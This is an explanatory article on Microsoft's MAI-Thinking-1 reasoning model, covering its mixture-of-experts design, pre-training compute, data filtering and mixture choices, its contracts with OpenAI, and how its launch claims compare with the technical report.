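# MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's first in-house reasoning model

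## What MAI-Thinking-1 is and why Microsoft built it

MAI-Thinking-1 is a large language model that Microsoft announced on 2 June 2026 at Build, its annual conference for software developers. It is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out intermediate steps before answering. The Superintelligence team at Microsoft AI built it. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and joined Microsoft in 2024, leads that division. The model takes in and produces only text. It has about 1 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and uses about 35 billion of them for any one piece of text. Its context window, the amount of text it can work with at once, is 256,000 tokens (words or parts of words), enough for a 600-page document according to Microsoft AI's launch announcement, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*.

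Suleyman's *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026) presented MAI-Thinking-1 as the flagship of seven new models. The other six were MAI-Code-1-Flash for programming, MAI-Image-2.5 and its faster Flash variant for images, MAI-Transcribe-1.5 for turning speech into text, and MAI-Voice-2 and MAI-Voice-2-Flash for turning text into speech. Microsoft first released MAI-Thinking-1 in a private preview (Thurrott, *Build 2026*, 2026) and opened it to the public in August.

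Microsoft was a large shareholder in OpenAI and had a licence to use OpenAI's models, including its reasoning models, until 2032, but it had no strong reasoning model of its own. Its announcement of MAI-Thinking-1 emphasised how the company built the model as much as what the model can do.

### How the model works and how Microsoft trained it

An ordinary language model starts its answer immediately and produces it one token at a time. Each token takes roughly the same amount of computation, so a hard problem gets more computation than an easy one only if the reply is longer. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, in which it can try a method, notice a mistake and start again before answering. The extra tokens take time and cost money, and the model has to learn how many to use for each problem. During training, MAI-Thinking-1 could eventually use up to 128,000 tokens on a single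 attempt, according to *MAI-Thinking-1*, the technical report Microsoft AI released with the model.

The two parameter counts come from the network's design, a mixture of experts. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and MAI-Thinking-1 has 78. Half of the layers each contain 512 small parallel networks, called experts, and a router that picks 8 of them for each token. The other 504 are not used for that token, but the next token may need them, so the computers running the model have to hold all 512 in memory. The model has 962 billion parameters in total, of which 34.7 billion are active for any one token. The active count largely determines how much computation a token takes, while the total determines how much memory the model fills. In its keynote, Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), Microsoft called the model medium-sized based on its active count. In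 total size, MAI-Thinking-1 is about as large as Kimi K2, a Chinese model with 32 billion active and 1 trillion total parameters.

Training had three stages. In pre-training, the network predicts each next token in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly, towards values that would have produced better predictions. Microsoft pre-trained the network on 30 trillion tokens. Mid-training continued this process with another 3.55 trillion tokens, selected from the same body of text to include more mathematics, science and code. The team also used longer stretches of text, which extended the context window from about 16,000 tokens to the full 256,000. Microsoft calls the pre-trained model MAI-Base-1.

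At this point a model can continue a text convincingly, but it has not learned to behave as an assistant or work through a long task. Reinforcement learning trains it to do both. The model attempts a problem many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the better attempts. The score can come from comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with a known one, or from running tests on code. Microsoft AI writes that MAI-Base-1 had never been trained on chains of thought from other reasoning models. The team began with a prompt asking for the reasoning before the answer, then relied on the scores to guide training. Microsoft trained three copies of the base model separately: one for science and mathematics, one for programming with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then merged the three and trained the resulting model in a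 short final run.

Developers can also build a reasoning model by distillation, which means training a "student" model to imitate worked solutions from a strong "teacher" model. Semafor credits distillation for the free models that Chinese firms such as DeepSeek have released, and reports that Suleyman refuses to allow it at Microsoft. The company concedes that distillation is faster, but objects that the student remains tied to the teacher's design choices and adapts badly to situations the teacher did not cover. The keynote speaker added a commercial objection: the teacher's training data indirectly shapes the student, and the student's maker can't inspect that data or vouch for it to customers.

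### The hill-climbing machine

Microsoft presented MAI-Thinking-1 as the first product of what it calls a hill-climbing machine. In computing, hill climbing is an old name for a simple search method that makes a small change, keeps it if the score goes up, and repeats. In the technical report, the hill-climbing machine is the whole process of making a model, including data pipelines, training infrastructure, tasks and rewards for reinforcement learning, and tests of ability and safety. Suleyman uses the term more loosely, for "an organization that can continuously improve, cycle after cycle".

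The name is partly branding, but it also describes how the team works. To judge a change to the network's design, the team trains a series of models of increasing size with the change, compares them with a series without it, and works out how much more computing the old design would need to reach the same quality. A change that passes becomes part of the baseline for the next comparison. MAI-Base-1 is the fifth generation of a design developed this way. The gains from reinforcement learning carry over too. When the team has a better base model, it trains that model on reasoning the previous model wrote, then continues reinforcement learning from there instead of starting over.

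A single model cannot show whether the machine is repeatable, but Microsoft has since offered some evidence. In July, Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) described how the company took MAI-Code-1-Flash, already adapted to the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, and trained it further on Excel tasks. Microsoft released more in-house models in November, as Dotson reported in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (2026).

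### Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). In return for its backing, it gained exclusive rights to OpenAI's models, which it used to build products such as its assistant Copilot. But the contract barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as capable as a person at most cognitive tasks, and capped the computing power it could use to train a model, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that the bar on AGI was to last until 2030. Suleyman called the cap "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size.

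An agreement on 28 October 2025 lifted the restriction. According to Microsoft's (2025) public summary, the company may now pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and its rights to OpenAI's models and products were extended to 2032. A limit on computing power now applies only if Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI has declared that AGI exists, and that limit is well above what the leading models of the time needed. A Microsoft model built without OpenAI's technology therefore has no contractual limit on its size. This may be another reason for Suleyman's rule against distillation, though he gives only the reasons above.

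Nine days later, on 6 November, Suleyman announced the Superintelligence team. Its chief scientist is Karén Simonyan, who came with him from the start-up Inflection in 2024.

A further amendment followed on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that it keeps its licence through 2032, but no longer exclusively, and that OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) takes that phrase to mean that the old clause ending the arrangement at AGI is gone.

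*Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, dates the change in Microsoft's approach to this April amendment. That seems too late, because Microsoft announced MAI-Thinking-1 only five weeks afterwards, and a model of this size takes far longer than that to train and test. The October agreement gave Microsoft room to build it. The April amendment let Microsoft's competitors sell OpenAI's products too, which made having its own model more valuable to Microsoft.

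The work behind MAI-Thinking-1 began before the team was founded. In November 2025, Suleyman told Fortune that the effort towards self-sufficiency had been going for about a year, and the earliest prototypes of the network ran on a previous generation of Nvidia chips. He later told Semafor that "we got here in six months". Six months before June is about when the team was founded.

Suleyman has other reasons for wanting in-house models besides freedom from a contract. He argues that Microsoft can be the cheapest of the leading suppliers if it designs its models for its own chips. Cost has also affected Microsoft's use of other companies' models. It told staff in some divisions that it would cut off their access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, partly because of the bill and partly so that they would use and improve Copilot. Suleyman also told The Verge, in an interview that AIChief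 quotes, that he wants Microsoft to become one of the top four AI laboratories, and that it is not one yet.

Microsoft has not separated from OpenAI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. In October 2025 Microsoft valued its stake in OpenAI at about $135 billion. Self-sufficiency here means having an alternative to OpenAI, and Suleyman described the arrangement to Fortune as the best of both worlds.

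### Earlier models, and the word "first"

Microsoft AI released an earlier language model, MAI-1-preview, for public testing on 28 August 2025, two months before the October agreement. Microsoft AI's *Two in-house models in support of our mission* describes it as the division's first foundation model trained end to end, a mixture of experts that used about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips for training. It was meant to follow instructions and answer consumers' everyday questions in Copilot. *Microsoft trained MAI-1 on 15,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that it entered in 13th place on LMArena, a site where users compare answers from anonymous models and vote.

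In the Build keynote, Microsoft called MAI-Thinking-1 "our first reasoning model", although it had released a reasoning model called MAI-DS-R1 in 2025. But that model was a version of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, that Microsoft had trained further. According to the model card, *MAI-DS-R1*, Microsoft wanted the model to answer questions that R1 refused because of Chinese political restrictions, and to have stronger protections against harmful requests. Microsoft used about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics with reported biases and 110,000 safety examples, and used R1 to generate the chains of thought and answers for them.

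The changes raised the share of questions the model would answer on a test set of censored topics from 30.7% to 99.3%, and attempts to draw harmful content out of it succeeded about half as often. Its reasoning ability still came from DeepSeek, and both models scored 73.3% on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils. Microsoft retired its hosted version on 27 February 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)*, but anyone can still download the weights.

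Microsoft's smaller Phi models also drew on a rival's work. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* describes them as distilled from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 models, and so calls MAI-Thinking-1 the first Microsoft reasoning model neither distilled nor adapted from another developer's. In its technical report, Microsoft calls the model its "first in-house reasoning model", which is the accurate version of the claim.

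### What Microsoft claimed at the launch

At Build, Microsoft said that MAI-Thinking-1 matched Claude Opus 4.6, then one of Anthropic's strongest models, on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of difficult software engineering tasks, with a score of 52.8%. It also said that human raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model than Opus. The raters worked for Surge, a company that supplies professional evaluators, and compared answers to 1,276 tasks without knowing which model had written each one. The keynote speaker called the raters independent, but in its announcement Microsoft describes Surge as a partner and says the two built the evaluation together. Opus 4.6 had come out in February, so matching it would still have left Microsoft some months behind. Suleyman acknowledged this when he compared the model with the state of the art of "just a few months ago".

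The other two claims concern where the model's abilities come from. Microsoft says it trained on data that are "clean, traceable, and enterprise-grade". In the keynote, it described the data's lineage as "commercially licenced", which is a stronger claim than the technical report supports, since the pre-training text described there combines licensed material with publicly available material, including web pages and public code. Microsoft also claimed "zero distillation" on stage. In the report, it says that it did not distill third-party models but did distill its own, by repeatedly training fresh copies on the reasoning of earlier ones and using the same technique to merge the three specialists.

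## Designing the network and running the pre-training

MAI-Base-1, the pre-trained model behind MAI-Thinking-1, is a Transformer, the kind of network used in nearly all large language models. It represents each token as a list of 6,656 numbers and passes the list through its layers one after another. Each layer first applies attention, which adds information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network, which processes each token's list separately. The team designed both steps to use less computation than in a standard Transformer, and tested on smaller models which savings were worthwhile.

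### One token's path through the network

The team split the text into tokens with o200k_base, an OpenAI tokenizer with a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens. Microsoft AI had seen some improvement from tokenizers it trained itself, but o200k_base already worked with its in-house tools.

In the attention step, the network compares the current token with earlier ones and takes more information from those that match best. To do this, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token in each layer. In a standard Transformer, the comparisons and the storage both grow with the length of the text, so processing the last token of a long document takes far more computation and memory than processing the first.

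MAI-Base-1 avoids most of this burden by using two kinds of attention. In 65 of its 78 layers, attention is local and covers a window of only 512 tokens. Every five local layers are followed by a global one, which covers the whole text. Information from the start of a document can therefore still reach the end, but only 13 layers have to store keys and values for all of it. At the maximum length of 262,144 tokens, this takes about a sixth of the storage that 78 global layers would need. Each layer also makes its comparisons in 80 parallel "heads", and groups of ten heads share the same keys and values, which cuts the storage by another factor of ten.

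The feed-forward step alternates between two designs. In 39 layers it is dense, so every token goes through the same network. In the other 39, the expert layers, the router scores each expert, picks 8, and weights their outputs by their scores. The published layer sizes imply that the experts hold about 942 billion of the model's 962 billion parameters, but account for only about 15 billion of the 34.7 billion used for any one token. The model can therefore store a great deal without much more computation per token.

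The experts do not fit on one chip, so during pre-training the team spread each layer's 512 experts over 64 chips, eight to a chip. Each token's numbers had to travel to the chips holding its experts, and the results had to come back. According to Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), this exchange can take up to 60% of training time in a model like DeepSeek-V3 if nobody optimises it. The experts also split the work into many small matrix multiplications, which leave much of each chip idle.

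MAI-Base-1 reduces the traffic by compressing each token's list from 6,656 numbers to 3,072 before sending it. It expands the combined result afterwards. *LatentMoE* (Elango, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method, and Nvidia uses it in its Nemotron 3 models. It cuts both the traffic and the expert weights that a chip has to load from memory by the compression factor, which is about 2.2 here. A list that is too short loses information the experts need, which limits the compression. The router avoids this problem by working from the uncompressed list.

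### How the team compared designs

Training a trillion-parameter model to test every idea is impractical, but an improvement that helps a small model often shrinks or disappears in a large one. The team therefore tests changes on a series of models of increasing size, which it calls a scaling ladder. The ladder has eight rungs, from 365 million active parameters in 12 layers to 35.6 billion in 78 layers. The number of layers determines the rest of a model's design, including the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, which is always 256/3 times the number of layers. MAI-Base-1 is the top rung with small adjustments to suit the hardware.

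Within any one test, every rung gets the same number of training tokens per active parameter. Most tests of the architecture used 100 to 200 tokens per parameter, which Microsoft AI considers close to the best use of a fixed computing budget. The final run used about 865. Training a smaller model for longer takes more computing at first, but the finished model needs less computing to run.

The team judges each model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text that it has not seen. Lower is better. The test texts come from nearly 40 private sets, and code has half the weight in the combined score. For the existing design, called the baseline, the team fits a curve that relates loss to the cost of training:

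$$L = f(C) = A\,C^{-\alpha} + E$$

*L* is the loss and *C* is the training compute, usually counted in arithmetic operations. *E* is the loss that would remain however much compute the team used, since no model can predict text perfectly. *A* sets the size of the part of the loss that training can remove, and *α* sets how quickly that part shrinks as compute increases.

Suppose a new design reaches loss *L′* at cost *C′*. The team runs the baseline's curve backwards to find what the old design would have had to spend to reach the same loss, and divides that by what the new design did spend. The result is the efficiency gain:

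$$EG = \frac{f^{-1}(L')}{C'}$$

For example, if a new design reaches a loss of 2.00 after 10²¹ operations and the baseline's curve reaches the same loss at 1.3 × 10²¹, the efficiency gain is 1.3. The baseline needs 30% more computation for the same result, so the new design saves about 23%. A value below 1 means the new design is worse.

Converting differences in loss into differences in compute makes small improvements easier to interpret. If *α* were 0.1, for example, a gain of 1.3 would lower the removable part of the loss by only 2.6%. The team also calculates the gain at several compute budgets and looks for changes whose benefit lasts as the models get larger.

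### Why only half the layers have experts

Many mixture-of-experts models have experts in nearly every layer. The team compared this design with its own alternating design, keeping the ratio of total to active parameters about the same. A version with 8 of 384 experts active in every layer was 0.94 times as efficient as the alternating design. A second version, with seven chosen experts plus one shared expert that every token uses, was 1.03 times as efficient.

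These figures count operations. When the team measured training time instead, the two versions scored 0.73 and 0.82, meaning that the alternating design reached the same loss in 82% of the time the better version took. Doubling the number of layers with experts doubles the exchanges between chips, and the small advantage in operations could not make up for that, so the team kept the alternating layout.

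Microsoft AI normally prefers to count a design's operations rather than time it, because engineers have spent years speeding up established designs and a new one can look slow only because it hasn't had that work. That caution applies here too, since the sizes of the earlier versions imply that the network had used an alternating layout since at least version 2, and the team was probably timing the rival layout on software tuned for the alternating one. The largest models in the comparison also had only 2.6 billion active parameters, a thirteenth as many as the final model. The result is good evidence of which layout suited Microsoft's software and chips, but weaker evidence of which is better in general.

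Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501 billion total and 23.4 billion active parameters. Beam has the same five-to-one pattern of attention and the same 512-token window as MAI-Base-1, but it has experts in 49 of its 52 layers and no shared expert. Like Microsoft, Reflection AI tests changes on a ladder with the same formula, and it treats any difference below 5% as noise. By that standard, Microsoft's 1.03 is a tie and its 0.82 is a clear difference. Reflection AI also found little useful signal in models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters, which would rule out the bottom rung of Microsoft's ladder.

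The team also used the ladder to choose the number of experts. It compared 256, 512 and 1,024, keeping 8 active each time. At the largest scale tested, 512 experts gave an efficiency gain of about 1.19 over 256, and 1,024 gave about 1.35. The benefit was greatest for general knowledge and smallest for languages other than English. Going up to 1,024 still helped, but more experts take up more memory in training and in use, so the team chose 512 as a compromise.

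### Four versions on the new chips

The team trained on Nvidia's GB200 chips from version 2 of the design onwards. For each version, it tracked the efficiency gain and the chips' utilisation, meaning the useful operations they perform as a share of their theoretical peak.

| Version | Active / total parameters | Layers | Experts per token | Utilisation before and after tuning | Efficiency gain over version 2 |
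|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23B / 600B | 54 | 4 of 192 | 18% → 22% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 23B / 600B | 54 | 4 of 192 | 22% → 22% | 1.40 |
| 4 | 23B / 611B | 66 | 8 of 512 | 16% → 20% | 1.69 |
| 5 (MAI-Base-1) | 35B / 1T | 78 | 8 of 512 | 18% → 20% | 1.69 |

In version 2, each expert had a fixed capacity and did not process tokens beyond it. Version 3 processes every token, however unevenly the tokens are distributed among the experts. This let the team use a better method of spreading tokens across the experts, and it saved the computation previously used to pad experts that were below capacity.

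Version 4 introduced the 512 experts and the compression. The smaller matrices were harder to run efficiently, and utilisation fell from 22% to 16% until the team rewrote parts of the software. Version 5 kept the same design but was larger, so memory ran short. At first the team made room by splitting the parameters across chips, but the chips then had to keep collecting them from each other. Moving intermediate results to the host computers' memory freed enough space that the chips no longer had to do this.

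Utilisation was 20% in version 5, compared with 22% in version 2, but each operation achieved 1.69 times as much. This suggests that an hour on one chip achieved about 1.5 times as much in version 5 as in version 2 (1.69 × 20/22).

### The pre-training run

The team pre-trained MAI-Base-1 on 8,192 GB200 chips at a single site. Microsoft's own Maia 200 chips can run the finished model but were not used to train it. The team processed the 30 trillion tokens in batches of about 134 million, which took roughly 224,000 steps.

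Models with many experts can become unstable, particularly at the start of training. With the usual random starting values, attention at first mostly averages the tokens together. The tokens become so similar that the router sends too many of them to the same few experts. In the team's illustration, the busiest expert received about four times its fair share. The team therefore set attention's output to zero at the start, so that the network first treats each token separately and gradually learns to combine them. This reduced the busiest expert's load to about 1.6 times its fair share and also improved quality on the ladder.

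The loss still jumped several times early in the run, mostly on code, and the jumps coincided with a large share of tokens going to a few experts. The loss recovered quickly each time. The team did not skip any data or change any settings during the run.

At 20% utilisation, each chip performed about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, out of a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵. Nvidia reached about twice that rate, 10.5 × 10¹⁴, on the same type of chip with DeepSeek-V3, which has a similar number of active parameters. But it used 256 chips and forced the tokens to spread evenly over the experts, and both conditions make training faster. The team also chose to give up some speed so that two runs with the same settings would produce bit-for-bit identical models. This makes faults easier to trace but rules out some of the fastest ways of adding numbers together.

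Beam is a fairer comparison because it is also a full training run on thousands of chips. Reflection AI reports 21% utilisation for it on 6,144 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. Microsoft's figure looks ordinary for such a run.

Utilisation describes the chips while training is going well. A second measure, goodput, accounts for time lost to problems by dividing the time the run would have taken without them by the time it actually took. Microsoft AI reports goodput of 90.0%, with 51 hours of overhead. Of those hours, 18 came from chips running slower than normal and 14 from training having stopped. Repeating work from the last saved copy of the model after a failure took 6.5 hours. Beam's goodput was 92.3% towards the end of its run.

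Microsoft does not state how long pre-training took. If the 51 wasted hours were 10% of the run, it lasted about 510 hours, or three weeks, of which 459 hours were productive.

The amount of computation can be estimated in two ways. A standard rule is that training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, which gives:

$$6 \times (34.7 \times 10^{9}) \times (30 \times 10^{12}) \approx 6.2 \times 10^{24}$$

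The other way is to multiply the 459 productive hours by the number of chips and the speed of each:

$$(459 \times 3{,}600) \times 8{,}192 \times (5 \times 10^{14}) \approx 6.8 \times 10^{24}$$

The second estimate is 8% higher. Most of the difference probably comes from the comparisons between tokens in the attention step, which Microsoft's measure of utilisation includes and the six-operations rule leaves out. For texts of 16,384 tokens, the length used in pre-training, these comparisons add about 0.5 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to account for the difference. The match shows that the size, token count, utilisation and goodput Microsoft reports are consistent with one another, but it doesn't independently confirm them, because all the inputs are Microsoft's own.

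This was a modest amount of computation by the standards of leading laboratories. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimates that the original GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ operations and that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model to pass 10²⁶, which is about 15 times the figure for MAI-Base-1. Mid-training added roughly 12% to Microsoft's total, and reinforcement learning required further computation.

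### How the base model compares with others

Ordinary benchmarks can underrate a base model by marking a correct answer wrong because of its format. The team instead measured how well each model predicts text, in bits per byte.

At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. A token given a probability of one half adds one bit to a total, a probability of one quarter adds two bits, and near-certainty adds almost none. The score is this total divided by the length of the text in bytes (a byte is one character in plain English text). Dividing by bytes rather than tokens makes scores comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. The score also shows how far the model could compress the text. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte, so a score of 0.244 means the text could shrink to about a thirty-third of its size.

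Microsoft AI compared MAI-Base-1 with four open-weight base models and with its own earlier 23-billion-parameter model, also trained on 30 trillion tokens. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Active / total parameters | Code | Questions and answers | Science and engineering | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 31B | 0.2594 | 0.4627 | 0.4386 | 0.4280 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37B / 685B | 0.2505 | 0.4549 | 0.4149 | 0.4075 |
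| Microsoft's earlier model | 23B / 612B | 0.2483 | 0.4511 | 0.4133 | 0.3937 |
| Kimi K2 | 32B / 1T | 0.2478 | 0.4459 | 0.4038 | 0.3853 |
| MAI-Base-1 | 35B / 1T | 0.2441 | 0.4421 | 0.3978 | 0.3844 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49B / 1.6T | 0.2401 | 0.4344 | 0.3939 | 0.3788 |

The models rank in the same order on all four tests. MAI-Base-1 beat every model except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.4 times as many active parameters. MAI-Base-1's lead over Kimi K2, the closest to it in size, was about 1.5% on code and on science and engineering, but only 0.2% on mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro led MAI-Base-1 by 1% to 1.7%. The earlier Microsoft model's result may be more impressive, since that model beat DeepSeek V3.2 on all four tests with 62% as many active parameters.

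Microsoft chose the four tests. The code test is the source code of YOLO, the team's own training software, and outside suppliers wrote the other three to order. Because the material is private, none of the models can have seen the answers in training, as often happens with public benchmarks. But the tests belong to the same collection that the team used to guide its work on MAI-Base-1. Over several versions, the team had chosen designs and data that lowered its scores on tests like these, and its competitors had not. That alone could explain a lead of about 1% over Kimi K2.

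The comparison also excludes models from OpenAI and Anthropic, because scoring a model this way requires the probability of every token, which most companies do not provide for the models they sell access to. It leaves out the team's multilingual tests as well, because they came from public sources that Microsoft had removed from its own training data but other developers might not have.

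## Choosing the training data, and what "clean" and "no distillation" mean

Microsoft pre-trained MAI-Base-1 on 30 trillion tokens from web pages, online PDFs, books, journals and public code on GitHub. The team processed all of this data in-house and used no training datasets published by other developers. At launch, Microsoft claimed that its data was clean and that it had used no distillation. The accuracy of those claims depends on what the team collected, what it removed and which tools it used.

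### From crawled pages to training text

Most of the web pages came from Microsoft's own crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Microsoft AI reports crawling about 1.2 trillion pages. Filters for adult content, piracy, blocked sites and breaches of Microsoft's policies reduced that to 794 billion. Removing exact copies left 423 billion, and then removing near-copies left 190 billion, of which 73 billion were in English.

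The team also took about 300 billion pages from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web. It kept only the latest version of each page, applied the same filters and removed pages already in its own crawl, which left 24.2 billion pages.

The team used an embedding model to turn each page into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Small classifiers used these numbers to score the page for qualities such as accuracy, educational value and clear writing. The team then discarded the lowest-scoring 70% of the English pages, along with pages that had odd punctuation or too much repetition. About 7.4 billion general English pages remained, and 2.8 billion of those, more than a third, came from the public archive Common Crawl.

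Web pages are written in HTML, which mixes the text with menus, links and layout instructions. The standard tool for extracting the text often damages equations and program code, so the team wrote a separate extractor for scientific pages. It puts equations into a consistent format and splits each page into sections. A language model then keeps or removes each section, but cannot add or rewrite anything. This produced 680 billion tokens of scientific text in English, of which only 76 billion were about mathematics. For Wikipedia, the team trained on the raw markup because it gave better results than the cleaned text, though it is about three times as long.

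The code from GitHub consisted of 1.26 trillion tokens of complete files, 4.5 trillion of commits and 1.19 trillion of pull requests. A commit is a recorded change to a program, and a pull request is a proposed set of changes together with the discussion about it. For commits, the model receives the files as they were before the change, but training scores only its prediction of the change. Most of the code data therefore teaches the model to edit existing programs, which is much of what a programming assistant does.

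### Removing duplicates

The web contains many copies of the same text. A large model can memorise text it sees repeatedly instead of learning something more general from it, and the larger the model, the sooner it runs out of new information. The team found that removing repeated text improved the model's pre-training scores and its later performance on reasoning tests.

The software finds repeated menus and footers by counting lines that recur across a site's pages. To find exact copies, it computes a short fingerprint of each document and looks for matches. Finding near-copies requires MinHash, a method that estimates how much two documents overlap without comparing them in full. The team treated documents as duplicates if their similarity was at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

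Other duplicates share few exact phrases. Some sites generate thousands of pages from one template, such as a calculator page for every sum. To find these, the team reduced each page to its most frequent tokens and compared the results. Programmers also write nearly identical solutions to well-known exercises without copying each other. For these, the team compared embeddings and kept only a few examples from each group of similar documents.

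In a final pass, the team removed duplicates across datasets by ranking the datasets and keeping each document only in the highest-ranked one that contained it. This makes experiments harder to interpret, because changing one dataset can move documents out of another. A dataset can then look more valuable even though the corpus has gained no new text.

### Removing test questions and AI-written text

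Benchmark questions often appear on GitHub with their answers, and a model that has seen them in training will score too well. Microsoft AI excluded all data from Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, and searched all its sources for passages that closely matched known test questions. It also removed every pull request used in SWE-Bench Verified, a test built from real software fixes. It does not mention removing the pull requests behind SWE-Bench Pro, the harder test it featured at the launch, though a broader filter covered coding problems used in its evaluations.

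The team concedes that these methods are imperfect. In some experiments, data chosen to improve coding also raised scores on obscure general knowledge, which the team attributes to leaked test questions. This is one reason the team used private tests to guide pre-training.

Microsoft AI also tried to remove text written by AI. A detection model scored web pages, and staff looked for sites with a lot of AI-generated material and excluded them. Such filters miss some text, and the company says only that it made "an effort" to remove it. The filtering was probably weakest for GitHub code. The team removed code produced by conventional tools, such as files generated by a compiler, but describes no step for finding code written by language models. The GitHub data run to June 2025, when many programmers were already using AI assistants.

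### Choosing the mixture

After this processing, the team had about 29 trillion different tokens in hundreds of datasets, and had to decide how much of each to use. It looked for the mixture that gave the lowest weighted average of the losses on its private tests:

$$\text{Target} = 0.5\,\text{Code} + 0.175\,\text{STEM} + 0.175\,\text{Mathematics} + 0.1\,\text{General knowledge} + 0.05\,\text{Multilingual}$$

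Each term is the average loss in one category, measured against a fixed reference model. STEM here excludes mathematics, which has its own term. The weights reflect Microsoft's priorities. A company that cared more about languages other than English would give them more than 5% and get a different mixture.

The team first trained several thousand small models, with 760 million to 4 billion active parameters, to see how each data source affected each test. On graduate-level physics problems, for example, PDFs and web pages on mathematics and science lowered the loss. General web text made little difference, and extra code did not help.

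The final search alternated between two steps. The team adjusted the shares of about ten broad categories while keeping the contents of each fixed, then adjusted the datasets within a category while keeping its share fixed. It did not let any dataset repeat more than eight times. The result was this mixture:

| Source | Share of training | Tokens used in training (trillions) | Different tokens available (trillions) | Average repetitions |
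|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 54.6% | 16.4 | 7.4 | 2.22 |
| STEM | 15.8% | 4.7 | 2.2 | 2.17 |
| Web text | 14.9% | 4.5 | 8.1 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics | 5.4% | 1.6 | 0.3 | 5.28 |
| PDFs | 4.7% | 1.4 | 2.7 | 0.53 |
| Books and journals | 3.1% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.65 |
| Other multilingual text | 1.6% | 0.5 | 8.1 | 0.06 |

A figure below 1 in the last column means the team did not use all the data it had. It left almost half of its general web text unused, but trained the model on the mathematics more than five times on average. It had plenty of ordinary text but was short of good mathematics. It also used only a sixteenth of the remaining multilingual text, as expected given how little weight the target gives other languages.

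### When the better mixture became the worse one

Using small models to search for a data mixture works only if the mixture that is best for them is also best for a large model. Researchers call this assumption rank invariance. While working on an earlier generation of the model, the team found a case where the assumption failed.

The team had prepared two training data mixtures. One was about 50% code, and the other gave much more weight to science and mathematics. The team trained models with about 5 billion parameters on both, then two models with 23 billion active parameters on about 20 trillion tokens each. The two larger models differed only in their mixture.

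On a private science test, the science-heavy mixture did better at the small size, as expected. At 23 billion parameters it was also ahead early in training, but the code-heavy mixture, which contained less science, overtook it about halfway through and finished with the lower loss.

The team examined the individual sources and found two with good scientific content but many near-duplicates and little variety. They made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture (about 2.4 trillion tokens out of 20 trillion) and 0.3% of the code-heavy one. The team suspects that these sources were very useful to a small model but too repetitive for a large one to keep learning from.

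That is plausible and fits the team's other findings on repetition, but the experiment does not establish it, because the mixtures also differed in other ways. Microsoft AI does not report a run that changed only the two suspect sources. Such a run would take a lot of compute. By the six-operations rule used earlier for MAI-Base-1, each of the large models took about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, a little under half of what MAI-Base-1 needed.

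The team now tests mixtures on its scaling ladder and looks at how their results change with size. For MAI-Base-1, it also retrained the most promising candidates with about 2.8 times as much compute as in the main search, and the best mixture stayed the best. But the final run used far more compute than these tests, so this check could not rule out another late reversal.

### Mid-training

For mid-training, the team kept the same sources but changed their proportions. Science and mathematics rose from 21% to 35%, while code stayed almost the same, at 55%. General web text, books and the other sources fell from 24% to 10% in total.

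The team also applied stricter filters. It looked for PDFs that were technically correct and worked through an analysis rather than listing facts. It removed web page and image files from lower-quality code repositories, where these files were mostly poor standalone pages.

Some sources had already been repeated enough in pre-training for the model to memorise parts of them. To find these sources, the team compared two checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training). The team measured how much of the improvement on each source came from tokens that the later checkpoint predicted with more than 99% confidence. A large share suggested memorisation, so the team limited how often that source could appear again.

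To extend the context window, the team trained on 3.4 trillion tokens in stretches of 65,536 tokens, then on 150 billion in stretches of 262,144. Training at the full length throughout would have used the chips inefficiently. In tests on smaller models, most of the benefit of the longer stretches appeared within the first 10% of the extension phase, which suggests that the models were adjusting to the new length rather than learning a new skill. Adding a larger share of long documents made no meaningful difference.

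### How Microsoft changed its description of the data

Microsoft described the data in different ways within a week of the launch. In an early copy of its launch post, Microsoft AI wrote that it had trained the model on "enterprise grade, clean and commercially licensed data". Later in the post, it called the data "appropriately licensed" and said it had excluded AI-generated content from pre-training.

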